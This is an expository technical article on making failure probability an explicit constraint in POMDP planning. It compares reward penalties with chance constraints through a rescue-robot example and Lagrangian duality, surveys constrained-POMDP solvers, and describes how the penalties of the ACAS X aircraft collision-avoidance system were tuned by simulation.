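# Making risk an explicit quantity in decisions under partial observability

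## Beliefs, rewards and the probability of failure

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that has to act without seeing the full state of its environment. The agent receives noisy observations, infers the probability of each possible state, and chooses its actions based on those probabilities. Such an agent could be a planetary rover whose sensors give only a rough idea of the ground ahead, or a collision-avoidance system that tracks another aircraft by imperfect surveillance. The model comes from operations research, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought techniques from that field to artificial intelligence, where the POMDP is now a standard framework for planning under uncertainty.

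An agent that cannot fully observe its state often cannot rule out that an action may end in catastrophe. The designer therefore has to either decide what probability of failure is acceptable or let other design choices determine it. The usual design does the latter, giving bad states a large negative reward and having the agent maximise its total reward. How often the agent will then fail is unknown until someone measures it.

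### The model and the belief

A POMDP has sets of states, actions and observations. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action. Observation probabilities give the chance of each observation, given the action just taken and the state it led to. A reward function assigns a number to each pair of state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

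Since the agent cannot see the state, it keeps a belief: a probability for every state, given its actions and observations so far. After each action $a$ and observation $o$ it revises the belief $b$ by Bayes' theorem:

$$b'(s') \propto Z(s',a,o)\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)$$

Here $T$ stands for the transition probabilities and $Z$ for the observation probabilities. The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, before the new reading is taken into account. Multiplying by the factor in front of it gives more weight to the states in which that reading was likely, and the sign ∝ means the agent rescales the results to add up to 1.

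In an example from *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023), a rover stands before a tunnel that may be rocky. It initially gives rocks a probability of 0.5, and its sensor is right 80% of the time. If the sensor reports rocks, the rocky state gets the weight 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and the clear state gets 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the updated probability of rocks is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.

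The answer equals the sensor's accuracy only because the prior was even. Had the rover begun with a probability of 0.05, the same report would have raised it only to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or about 0.17. A rare danger is still improbable after a fairly good alarm goes off. If the sensor's errors are independent, a second report of rocks would raise the rover's belief from 0.8 to about 0.94, and a report of clear ground would return it to exactly 0.5.

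In that example the tunnel does not change, so the prediction step has no effect on the belief. If loose stones had a 10% chance of blocking a clear tunnel between two readings, the rover would first raise its belief that the tunnel is blocked from 0.8 to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82, and then apply the new reading.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take for each belief, or for each history of actions and observations. The standard aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward from the initial belief $b_0$:

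$$V^{\pi}(b_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;b_0\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward ten steps away gets about 60% of its full weight. Many safety problems have a fixed last step, so the designer can drop the discount. Because the expectation covers everything the agent might later observe, the best policy sometimes uses a step only to observe again, if a sharper belief would add more reward than the step gives up.

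### Failure over a whole run

The model so far does not single out catastrophic outcomes, so the designer specifies a failure set, which contains the states or state-action pairs that count as failures. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) consider a chemical plant that may explode if temperature or pressure passes some threshold. The reward is the plant's yield. They think it inappropriate to include the explosion in the reward, at least where lives are at stake, so they treat the probability of reaching an error state as a separate quantity.

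For POMDPs that quantity is the execution risk: the probability, from the present belief, that a policy will enter the failure set at least once before it ends. In the notation of Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024), in *ConstrainedZero*, with $\mathcal{F}$ for the failure set, it is

$$F^{\pi}(b_0)=\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\left[\bigvee_{t=0}^{\infty}\big((s_t,a_t)\in\mathcal{F}\big)\;\middle|\;b_0\right]$$

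The large ∨ means "or", so the expression covers failure at step 0 or any later step. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) writes the probability of failure as 1 minus the probability that every state along the run is safe. The definition refers to the hidden states, so a failure counts even if the agent never notices it.

Execution risk is the probability that the agent fails at some point during the whole run. It is easy to confuse with the failure probability of a single step, which the agent can compute from its belief by adding up the probabilities of the states in which the action would fail. *Heuristic Search in Dual Space for Constrained Fixed-Horizon POMDPs with Durative Actions* (Khonji and Khalifa, 2023) gives an example in which a robot crosses a grid and has a 0.1 chance of slipping into a fire at each of two points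 on its route. Each step alone would meet a limit of 0.1, but the route's execution risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, because the robot can fail at the first point, or survive it and fail at the second. Over a hundred independent steps with a 1% risk each, the execution risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Under partial observability, the steps of a run are often not independent. Suppose a machine has a hidden fault with probability 0.1, and the fault makes all ten steps of a run fail. Seen from the start, each step has a failure probability of 0.1, and the execution risk is also 0.1, because either all ten steps fail or none do. If the steps were independent with the same individual probabilities, the execution risk would be about 0.65. Execution risk therefore depends on how the steps' failures are related as well as on their individual probabilities.

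The expected number of failures does not determine the execution risk either. It is 1 in both versions of the ten-step example, although one run in ten contains a failure in the first version and about two in three do in the second. The expected number is never smaller than the execution risk, and it is larger whenever a run may contain more than one failure.

The expected total cost of a run equals its probability of failure if the first failure has a cost of 1, nothing else has a cost, and the cost is not discounted. Geibel and Wysotzki give a short proof of this. The total cost is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not, and the expected value of such a variable is the probability that it equals 1. In their model, the cost can occur only once because an error state ends the run. Khonji and Khalifa point out that a run need not end at a failure in general, and where it continues, the designer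 can add a flag to the state that records whether a failure has already happened.

With discounting, the expected cost no longer equals the execution risk, and the gap can be large. For example, if $\gamma = 0.95$, a policy that is certain to fail at step 50 has an execution risk of 1 but an expected discounted cost of about 0.08.

### Four ways to handle failure

The oldest and simplest method is to penalise failure in the reward. The designer subtracts a penalty weight λ from the reward when a failure occurs, and the agent maximises the resulting reward. This method needs no separate limit on risk and works with any POMDP algorithm.

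An expected-cost constraint leaves penalties out of the reward and instead limits the average total of a separate cost, such as energy used or damage to the wheels. A POMDP with such a limit is called a constrained POMDP (C-POMDP). The average covers all possible futures from the initial belief, so low-cost runs can offset high-cost ones.

With a chance constraint, the designer directly limits the execution risk to at most Δ, for example 0.01. A POMDP with this limit is a chance-constrained POMDP (CC-POMDP). In *RAO*\*, Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) systematically derived execution risk for partially observable problems, using a recursion that an agent can apply as its belief changes.

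A risk measure turns a distribution of losses into one number, which the agent minimises or keeps below a limit. The worst possible loss is one such measure. Another is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 5%.

Chance constraints and expected-cost constraints overlap more than their definitions suggest. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) criticizes expected-cost constraints because they bound only an average and cannot guarantee a limit on the probability of a violation. For most costs the objection is fair. In the cave example, rough ground costs the rover 10 and the limit on the expected cost is 5, so the constraint allows damage in half of all runs. But if the cost is 1, charged at the first failure and undiscounted, its average is the execution risk, so limiting one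 limits the other. *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* (2019) uses this relationship. For runs that end at a failure, it converts any chance-constrained problem into an expected-cost problem, so an algorithm for expected-cost problems also solves chance-constrained ones.

Risk measures usually apply to the agent's total reward or loss, and a poor total is not the same event as a failure. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018), for instance, limits the probability that a run's payoff falls below a threshold, which is a probability constraint without a failure set. Geibel and Wysotzki found that the difference can be large. In their grid world, every policy has the same worst outcome, so a worst-case measure gives them all the same value. Variance does not single out the dangerous policies either, because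 a policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible has no higher variance than one that heads for the goal as fast as possible. Such measures protect against failure only to the extent that failures affect the total reward or loss.

### A price or a limit

How a penalty differs from a limit is a matter of simple algebra. Suppose the penalty falls at most once in a run and without discount. The agent then maximises its expected reward minus λ times its execution risk. Offer it a second policy that earns $g$ more in expected reward and adds $p$ to the probability of failure. The agent will switch whenever

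$$g > \lambda p$$

With λ = 1,000, a gain of 10 justifies up to one extra percentage point of risk, and a gain of 500 justifies up to fifty. Any gain above 1,000 justifies certain failure. In an environment with little to gain, the same agent will be very cautious, and an observer might conclude that it is safe. λ therefore sets the exchange rate between reward and failure, but the level of risk also depends on what the environment offers. If the designer uses discounting, the exchange rate also depends on when the failure occurs. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a penalty of 1,000 for a failure at step 50 is worth only about 77 at the start.

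Trading reward against the probability of failure can be reasonable. People who drive to work accept a small chance of death for an ordinary gain, and a designer may know quite well how bad a failure would be. The approach is a problem when the requirement is a failure rate, as it often is in aviation, and the designer can adjust only the penalty for failure.

One way to keep the probability of failure within a limit is to adjust the relative weight of reward and risk. Geibel and Wysotzki's learning algorithm estimates the two separately, starts with a low weight on reward, and raises it until the risk passes the user's threshold. This works only because the algorithm keeps measuring the risk. The weight it finds is specific to the task, so the search has to start again if the rewards change.

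Sometimes no penalty λ on risk leads to the policy the designer wants. For example, a safe policy might earn 10 with no risk, a middling one 14 with a risk of 0.05, and a bold one 30 with a risk of 0.20. The agent prefers the bold policy for any λ below 100 and the safe one for any λ above 100. It never chooses the middling policy, even though that is the best of the three under a risk limit of 0.1. Choosing between the safe and bold policies by a coin toss would give a higher expected reward of 20, with a risk of exactly 0.1. But *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* notes that users rarely trust random choices in safety-critical systems. Their distrust is understandable, because half the time the agent would be following a policy with twice the permitted risk.

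A chance constraint is awkward because it ignores differences in risk below the limit and rules out any policy above it, whatever the reward. With a limit of Δ = 0.01, the agent will choose a policy with a risk of 0.0099 over one with no risk if the reward is even slightly higher, but it will reject a policy with a risk of 0.0101 however large the gain.

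## A rescue planner whose penalties do not set its risk

In *An online algorithm for constrained POMDPs*, Undurti and How (2010) used a constrained POMDP to plan for a team of human and robotic first responders in a city. They showed that the usual approach of turning each constraint into a large penalty fails to give good solutions even in a relatively simple planning problem. Khonji and Khalifa, who cite the result, describe the failure as behaviour that is either too risky or too cautious. They add that tuning penalties by hand burdens the designer, who can hardly test every scenario.

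A designer may not be able to reach every level of caution by adjusting λ. As with the safe, middling and bold policies earlier, there may be no value of λ at which a penalty selects the policy that a risk limit would. A rescue example shows why.

### Three policies and one penalty

Suppose a rescue robot must choose how to reach a casualty in a damaged building. Policy A keeps the robot outside, with no risk and no reward. Policy B sends it along a slow side passage, with a 2% risk of failure and an expected reward of 4. Policy C sends it through the main hall, with a 10% risk and an expected reward of 30. The designer will accept an execution risk of at most 5%. C exceeds that limit and A earns nothing, so B is the best single policy.

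Now suppose the designer uses a penalty instead of the limit. Each policy's score is its reward minus λ times its risk:

| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Chosen policy | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 2 | 20 | C | 10% |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 10 | C | 10% |
| 290 | 0 | −1.8 | 1 | C | 10% |
| 310 | 0 | −2.2 | −1 | A | 0% |
| 325 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 | A | 0% |
| 400 | 0 | −4 | −10 | A | 0% |

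B beats A only if λ is below 200 and beats C only if λ is above 325, so no value of λ meets both conditions. A designer who raised λ in steps from 100 to 290 would measure a risk of 10% every time and might conclude that the penalty has no effect. But just above 300, the robot stops entering the building.

The switching point also changes with the rewards. If C's reward rises by a tenth, to 33, the robot goes through the main hall at a penalty of 310, which previously kept it outside.

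### Why the penalty misses B

The cause is easiest to see on a graph of reward against risk:

```
reward
 30 |                                       C
    |                                   .
    |                               .
    |                           .
    |                       .
 15 |                   M
    |               .
    |           .
    |       .
    |   .   B
  0 A-----------------------------------------
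    0       2           5                   10   risk (%)
```

For a given λ, policies with equal scores lie on a line of slope λ. The policy with the best score is the first one that a line of that slope touches as it is lowered from above. The line touches A first if its slope is above 300, C first if it is below 300, and both at once if it is exactly 300. It can never touch B first, because B lies below the dotted line from A to C. At 2% risk, the dotted line has a height of 6, and B earns only 4.

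The dotted line is the concave hull of the three points, the lowest curve that lies on or above all of them without bending upwards. Penalties can select only policies on the hull. If B earned 8 instead of 4, it would be a corner of the hull, and any λ between 275 and 400 would select it.

This matters less when an agent has thousands of policies that differ slightly, because the hull may then have many corners close together, and some λ will probably give a risk near the limit. The gaps are likely to be widest when the agent has a few very different options, such as entering a building or staying out.

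### Lagrangian duality

One answer from optimisation theory is to let the robot choose at random. If it tosses a fair coin between A and C, its execution risk is 5% and its expected reward is 15, almost four times that of B. This mixture is point M on the graph. Other odds give the other points on the dotted line between A and C.

The theory also connects the limit with the penalty. Write $R(\pi)$ for a policy's expected reward and $F(\pi)$ for its execution risk. The Lagrangian combines them:

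$$L(\pi,\lambda)=R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(F(\pi)-\Delta\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

If a policy meets the limit, $F(\pi)\le\Delta$, so its Lagrangian is at least as large as its reward. The maximum of the Lagrangian over all policies is therefore an upper bound on the best reward within the limit, for any λ. In the example, this bound is 20 at λ = 200, 15 at λ = 300 and 20 again at λ = 400.

The lowest bound is 15, which is also what the coin toss earns. For problems of this kind, under mild conditions, the lowest bound equals the best permitted reward when policies may be random. The best single policy earns only 4, and the difference of 11 is the duality gap.

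A penalty weight of λ = 300 fits the constrained optimum, but at that weight A and C both score 0, and so does every mixture of them. An agent that maximises the score has no reason to prefer tossing a fair coin between them to choosing C every time, so the odds have to come from the limit. The same weight is correct for a limit of 1%, 5% or 9%, because all of these lie on the same straight stretch of the hull. An observer who knew λ therefore could not tell which limit the designer had in mind.

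λ = 300 is the rate at which the reward the robot can earn increases with permitted risk, so each extra percentage point of risk allows 3 more reward. This rate depends on the best available policies. If better sensors cut C's risk to 8%, for instance, the rate rises to 375.

The designer therefore has to search for λ. One method, called dual ascent, adjusts it after each trial in proportion to how far the risk was from the limit:

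$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big\{0,\ \lambda+\alpha\,\big(F(\pi_\lambda)-\Delta\big)\big\}$$

Here $\pi_\lambda$ is the best policy at the current weight and $\alpha$ sets the step size. With $\alpha = 100$ and a start at 288, the robot chooses C, whose risk is 0.05 above the limit, so λ rises by 5 at each step until it reaches 303. The robot then chooses A, whose risk is 0.05 below the limit, and λ drops back to 298. After that the search alternates between C and A, and their shares approach the even mixture given by the theory. With a limit of 2%, the robot would eventually choose C one time in five.

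Each step of this search requires solving the whole planning problem and estimating the resulting risk. Designers of aircraft collision avoidance systems have done a similar search by hand, adjusting penalties between rounds of simulation.

Over a thousand missions, the coin toss would lead to about fifty failures, as would any policy with a 5% risk, which may satisfy an operator responsible for a whole fleet. But the earlier objection to random choices still holds for a single mission, and Khonji and Khalifa consider random policies arguably unsuitable where risk matters.

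### Searching with the limit in place

Undurti and How built the constraint into the search. Their algorithm works online, choosing each action during the mission from the planner's current belief. *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent* (Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2022) describes the algorithm's two parts.

Before the mission, the designers compute a conservative policy that keeps violations of the constraint as low as possible, which lets the planner estimate the violations still to come from a given belief. During the mission, the planner searches ahead through possible actions and observations to a fixed depth. At the end of each branch, it adds the precomputed estimate of later violations, and it removes unsafe branches. It then picks the action with the best reward among those that remain.

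Suppose the limit is 5% and a plan has a 1% risk over the next three steps. If the conservative policy would add 2% after that, the planner can keep the plan. If those three steps would leave the robot deep in an unstable building, where even the conservative policy has a 7% risk, the planner rejects the plan, however much reward those steps would bring. Stopping the search after three steps might reduce the robot's reward, but estimating the conservative policy's risk keeps the planner from overlooking a danger at step four.

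This kind of planner needs no exchange rate between reward and failure. Given A, B and C, it would remove C and choose B. But it depends on the precomputed estimate. If the estimate is too low, the robot can break the limit, and if it is too high, the robot will give up safe opportunities.

Undurti and How found that, on an example problem, their algorithm produced policies comparable to those of an offline solver, which works out a complete policy in advance. One example is limited evidence, but this is a good result for a planner that has to decide as it goes.

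A team adds a difficulty because its members have to share the permitted risk. In *Planning under uncertainty and constraints for teams of autonomous agents*, Undurti (2011) first studied a decentralised method that limited how much risk each vehicle could take. He found that this limit kept vehicles from adapting when their surroundings changed, so he introduced a second method in which the vehicles reach a consensus and individual vehicles can take more risk.

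The three policies show what such an exchange could be worth. Suppose two robots each face that choice, and the designer limits the sum of their risks to 10%. If each is allowed 5%, both choose B and the team earns 8. If one robot gives its 5% to the other, it stays outside, the other takes the main hall, and the team earns 30.

### Solvers and the multiplier

The mathematics of constrained decisions is older than the work on rescue robots. The standard treatment is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which deals with agents that can see the state. Its main tool is a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and limits are weighted sums of the unknowns. Here the unknowns are the expected discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state. Total reward and total cost are weighted sums of these frequencies, so a limit on cost adds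 only one constraint to the program. The frequencies also give the policy. For example, if the agent takes one action 30 times and another 10 times in the same state, it should choose the first with probability 0.75.

In this method the designer does not set the multiplier λ. The solver finds the frequencies directly and produces the right λ as a by-product. Kim, Lee and colleagues cite another result from Altman's book in *Point-Based Value Iteration for Constrained POMDPs*, that an optimal policy needs no more random choices than there are constraints. With one constraint, the agent has to randomise between two actions in at most one state.

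Geibel and Wysotzki's learning algorithm, first published in 2005, does search over weights. In the three-policy example, it would go straight from A to C without finding B, so the last policy within the limit would be A.

Partial observability makes the linear program much harder to solve, because beliefs replace states and an agent may be able to reach infinitely many of them. Isom, Meyn and Braatz (2008), in *Piecewise Linear Dynamic Programming for Constrained POMDPs*, therefore extended a standard POMDP method that stores each candidate plan as a list of its expected values, one for each hidden state. A solver can use this list to compute the plan's value at any belief. Isom and colleagues gave every plan a second list for the constrained cost. Their solver keeps a plan if, at some belief, it meets the cost limit and has a higher value than every other plan that meets it. This method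 also has no multiplier, but it needs a yes-or-no variable for each competing plan to record whether that plan meets the limit, which makes the problem slower to solve.

One motivating problem is the inspection of bridges and airframes, where engineers see the damage imperfectly. The owner wants to spend as little as possible on maintenance while keeping the probability of structural failure to about one in a million. This requirement is already a limit on risk, so finding a penalty with the same effect would be extra work.

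Kim and colleagues (2011) made two objections to this approach. The first is that it considers only deterministic policies, and they constructed a small problem to show the resulting loss. An agent can act only once, at a cost of 1. If it acts immediately, it earns a reward of 1, but with each step it waits, the probability that acting still earns this reward falls by a tenth. The discount factor is 0.9, and the limit on expected discounted cost is 0.95.

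A deterministic agent cannot act at once, since that has a cost of 1, which exceeds the limit. It waits one step, which reduces the discounted cost to 0.9 and the expected reward to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. It is still certain to incur the cost, and meets the limit only because of the discount. A random policy that acts at once with probability 0.95, and otherwise never acts, has an expected reward of 0.95 and an expected cost of exactly 0.95.

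Their second objection is that Isom and colleagues apply the limit at every intermediate step, although the problem limits only the expected total from the start. This can exclude good policies. If one sensor reading in ten leads to a situation where every plan exceeds the limit, the average over all readings may still be within it, but the stricter rule rejects the policy. Ho and colleagues later argued for limits that depend on the agent's history, because a limit on the average alone can lead an agent to abandon its own plan partway through.

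The method that Kim and colleagues proposed keeps track of an "admissible cost", the expected cost that the agent can still incur without breaking the limit. After each action the agent subtracts the expected cost and divides by the discount factor:

$$d_{t+1}=\frac{d_t-C(b_t,a_t)}{\gamma}$$

With an allowance of 5, an expected cost of 1 and $\gamma = 0.95$, the new allowance is about 4.2. At each step the agent solves a small linear program to find the best mixture of stored plans within its allowance, then draws one plan from that mixture at random and resets the allowance to that plan's expected cost. In the rescue example, the agent's allowance would be 10% after drawing C and zero after drawing A.

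Kim and colleagues tested the method on a spoken dialogue system that sells tickets between three cities and mishears the customer 20% of the time. The model has 1,945 states. Each question reduces the reward, and issuing the wrong ticket has a cost of 1. As they lowered the limit on this cost from 0.2 to 0.1 and then 0.05, the system asked more questions before selling a ticket. The designer could thus set the error rate directly, which the penalty did not allow for the rescue robot. However, Kim and colleagues warn that the resulting policy can exceed the limit, because the solver estimates costs from a sample of beliefs.

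Poupart, Malhotra and colleagues returned to the linear program in *Approximate Linear Programming for Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2015). Their solver uses a finite sample of beliefs and represents any other belief as a weighted average of these. On benchmark problems, it found better policies in less time than the method of Kim and colleagues.

They also examined the program's dual, an equivalent problem in which the unknowns are the values of the beliefs and a weight, or multiplier, for each cost. The dual combines reward and costs into a single score, just as a penalty does, but it optimises the weights together with the values. Penalties are hard to set by hand because the right weights are part of the solution, so the designer doesn't know them until the problem is solved.

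Because of the averaging, the policy's true cost can be higher or lower than the limit. Poupart and colleagues suggest computing the true cost afterwards and, if it is too high, repeating the process with a stricter artificial limit until the policy meets the original one. This still requires tuning, but the designer tunes the limit and checks the policy's true cost directly.

These offline methods need an explicit model and become impractical for very large problems. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*, published by Lee, Kim and colleagues in 2018, presents an algorithm called CC-POMCP that avoids both difficulties. It needs only a black-box simulator, a program that produces sample outcomes but not their probabilities. The algorithm simulates many possible futures from the present belief to estimate the reward and cost of each action. It again uses the multiplier λ, but adjusts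 it by dual ascent during the simulations and searches for it afresh at each decision.

### Newer solvers

Jamgochian and colleagues extended this method to continuous states, actions and observations, such as positions and angles. They also compared a limit on cost with a range of penalties. In their test, an agent starts near position 2 without knowing exactly where it is. It earns 100 if it stops within 1 of position 0, and loses 100 if it stops anywhere else. It can find out where it is by moving to a lit area around position 10, but there is a cliff beyond position 12, where every step adds a cost of 1. The limit on the expected discounted cost is 0.1.

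Without the limit, the planner favoured a jump of 10 towards the light. From an average start of 2, that jump takes the agent past the edge about half the time. With the limit, a version of the planner moved 5 instead. Over 100 simulations, the constrained planner averaged a reward of 17.1 and a cost of 0.09.

The paper then removes the limit, subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, and reports 100 simulations for each of several values of λ. The constrained planner's result lay above the hull of the penalised results. The paper concludes that a constrained solver can earn more reward at the same cost and that the designer doesn't have to search over λ.

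The second conclusion is sound, but the first needs qualification. With perfect solvers, no policy could lie above the hull, since penalties can reach every corner of it. A result above the hull means the penalised planner had not found the best policies, the values of λ were too far apart, or chance affected the averages. The choice of planner mattered a great deal in any case. Another of their constrained algorithms earned 51.9 on the same problem at half the cost.

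An automatic search for λ also depends on an accurate estimate of cost. In the same experiments, the ordinary way of averaging simulated costs gave a move of 5 an expected cost of 0.32, because the average included reckless later actions that a sensible agent would avoid. This made the planner too cautious. Counting only the lowest-cost later action reduced the estimate to zero.

Even so, NASA JPL (2023) listed poor scalability among the drawbacks of C-POMDP algorithms, in a poster on planning with safety guarantees. It also noted that the alternative, an extra penalty on bad end states, has to be handcrafted.

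Other recent work has returned to deterministic policies. Khonji and Khalifa (2023) turn the planning problem into an integer program, in which each possible action after each possible history gets a variable that must be 0 or 1. For the rescue robot, with one variable per policy, the program would be:

$$\max\ 4x_B+30x_C\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0.02x_B+0.10x_C\le 0.05,\quad x_A+x_B+x_C=1$$

The program chooses B if its variables must be whole numbers, and half A and half C if they may be fractions. It can therefore find either the best single policy or the best random one, and neither requires choosing a penalty. However, the program becomes large because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Khonji and Khalifa reduce the work by solving a series of partial programs and ignoring histories that look unpromising.

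*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial-Time* (2024) shows that near-optimal deterministic policies can be computed quickly for some kinds of constraint. The main condition is that a solver can build up a policy's cost recursively, from one step and one state to the next. Several kinds of constraint fail this condition. For chance constraints, one of the paper's examples, even a good approximation is provably intractable in general. Execution risk, however, equals an expected cost when a run ends at its first failure, so a solver can compute it recursively.

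## Aircraft collision avoidance tuned by simulation

In the rescue example, the designer could not get the desired policy with any penalty for failure. The best practical case for penalties comes from aviation. The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) advises pilots by minimising a sum of penalties, and it sets no explicit limit on the probability of a collision. In simulation it still has a lower collision risk than its predecessor and interrupts pilots less often. Its designers achieved this by measuring the risk of each version and adjusting the penalties until they were satisfied with the results.

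The predecessor is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It acts in the last minute or so before a possible collision, after flight planning and air traffic control have failed to keep two aircraft apart. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines, works out whether a climb or a descent would separate the aircraft more, and picks the mildest instruction in that direction that gives enough vertical separation. Many other rules cover special situations.

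Those rules are hard to change. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) report in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* that version 7.1 of TCAS took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes. Engineers no longer knew the reasons for some of the rules. In *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010) therefore proposed that engineers model the aircraft, pilots and sensors and agree on the costs, and that a computer derive the best advice.

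### How ACAS X chooses its advice

*Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software* (Lepird, 2015) lists five parts of an encounter's state: the relative altitude of the two aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the advice now in force, and the time until they lose horizontal separation. ACAS X cannot observe all of these exactly, partly because altimeters are noisy and it relies on the altitude the other aircraft reports. It therefore represents its belief as a weighted set of possible states, whereas TCAS uses a single best estimate.

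The largest penalty is for a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. Smaller penalties discourage the system from disturbing the pilot. They apply to issuing an alert and to strengthening one, for example from a climb of 1,500 feet per minute to one of 2,500. The penalty is especially high for a reversal, such as an instruction to descend just after one to climb, because it can destroy a pilot's trust. The system also receives a small reward for ending an alert.

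Before any flight, a computer calculates the expected future cost of every action in every state:

$$Q(s,a)=C(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\min_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

Here $C$ is the immediate cost and $T$ again stands for the transition probabilities. The results go into a lookup table. During flight, the system averages the table's values over its belief once a second and chooses the action with the lowest average, $\sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a)$.

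Suppose a near mid-air collision carries a penalty of 1 and an alert a penalty of 0.01. The system estimates a 90% probability that the other aircraft will pass safely overhead and a 10% probability that it is on a collision course. On a collision course, half of encounters end in a near mid-air collision if the system stays silent and one in twenty if it advises a descent. The expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for silence and 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.015 for the descent. The system therefore advises a descent, whereas one that acted only on the most likely state, a safe pass, would stay silent.

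Averaging the table in this way is an approximation called QMDP. The table's values assume that the agent can see the state from the next step onwards, so they can make waiting look better than it is. Lepird notes that the method is sometimes suboptimal but generally works well for ACAS X. The table's expected costs can still be too low, which is one more reason not to read the collision risk from them.

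### From costs to collision risk

Like λ, the costs in ACAS X set only an exchange rate. The level of risk also depends on how often aircraft have dangerous encounters, how good the surveillance is and how quickly pilots respond.

The designers measure the result with the risk ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio}=\frac{P(\text{near mid-air collision with the system})}{P(\text{near mid-air collision without it})}$$

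If each encounter counts as one run, the numerator is the execution risk of the system's policy, averaged over encounters. A ratio of 0.05 means the system removes 95% of the risk. The remaining cases include induced near mid-air collisions, which would not have happened if the system had not issued an alert. Holland and colleagues write that these typically receive more attention than the ones the system fails to prevent.

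The risk ratio does not give an absolute rate of failure. Suppose there would be one near mid-air collision per 100,000 flight hours without a collision avoidance system. A risk ratio of 3.60% would lower that rate to one per 2.8 million hours, and a ratio of 1.48% would lower it to one per 6.8 million. If heavier traffic doubled the number of dangerous encounters, both rates would double while the ratios stayed the same.

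An absolute requirement in aviation is usually a target level of safety, the highest accident rate that authorities will accept for some kind of operation. For example, the International Civil Aviation Organization uses a target of five fatal accidents per billion flight hours from loss of vertical separation where airliners cruise 1,000 feet apart. Planners typically start from past accident rates, tighten them to allow for growing traffic, and assign each type of accident a share of the total. The target is a judgement about tolerable risk, and it acts like a chance constraint per hour of flight.

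Holland and colleagues required ACAS X to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure, with priority given to safety. The people who judge the results of the cost calculation therefore apply a risk limit that the calculation itself does not contain.

### The tuning loop

The work repeats the same steps:

1. Engineers choose the costs and other settings.
2. A computer solves the decision problem and fills the lookup table.
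3. The engineers simulate a large set of encounters with that table and count near mid-air collisions, alerts, reversals and other events.
4. A surrogate model, which is a cheap statistical approximation of the simulator, predicts how untested settings would perform and proposes which to try next.
5. Analysts compare the results with TCAS, examine individual encounters and rank the faults.
6. The engineers change the costs or add new ones, and the loop starts again.

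The engineers can also skip the surrogate model and adjust the costs by hand, but each trial is slow. Lepird reports that one evaluation took about 20 minutes on 512 computing nodes. A standard genetic algorithm, which makes new designs from the best old ones, would need nearly three months to run 50 generations of 100 designs.

Smith (2013), in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling*, needed only 120 evaluations. He spread the first 40 across the range of possible settings and fitted a Kriging model to the results. This model assumes that similar settings perform similarly. For any untested setting, it gives a predicted score and an uncertainty, which is greater far from the tested settings.

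Smith then tested the setting with the highest expected improvement, refitted the model and repeated this 80 times. If $y_{\min}$ is the best score so far, with lower scores better, and $Y(x)$ is the uncertain score of setting $x$, the expected improvement is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max\{0,\;y_{\min}-Y(x)\}\right]$$

Suppose the best score so far is 0.0078. The model predicts 0.0076 for one setting, with almost no uncertainty, so the expected improvement is about 0.0002. It predicts 0.0085 for another, which is worse, but with a standard deviation of 0.002. The second setting has a larger expected improvement, about 0.0005, because it has a fair chance of scoring much better than predicted, so the search would test it first. Choosing settings this way keeps the search from testing only designs close to the best one already found.

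### Fifteen months of changes

Holland and colleagues describe nine rounds of tuning over fifteen months. All nine versions had a much lower collision risk than TCAS, so most of the effort went into making the alerts acceptable to pilots and controllers.

The first version issued nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one simulated encounter it reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The engineers raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal in the same encounter infinite. The infinite penalty prohibited further reversals instead of weighing them against other outcomes.

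The first three versions also alerted less often than TCAS but issued more of the climb and descend instructions that disrupt traffic most. The engineers raised the general penalty for an alert and added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one. Later versions replaced many of the disruptive instructions with milder ones, such as "level off".

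The final version compared with TCAS as follows:

| Measure | Change from TCAS | Encounters used |
|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | −59% | Millions generated by a model |
| All alerts | −59% or −50% | Recorded, then simulated again |
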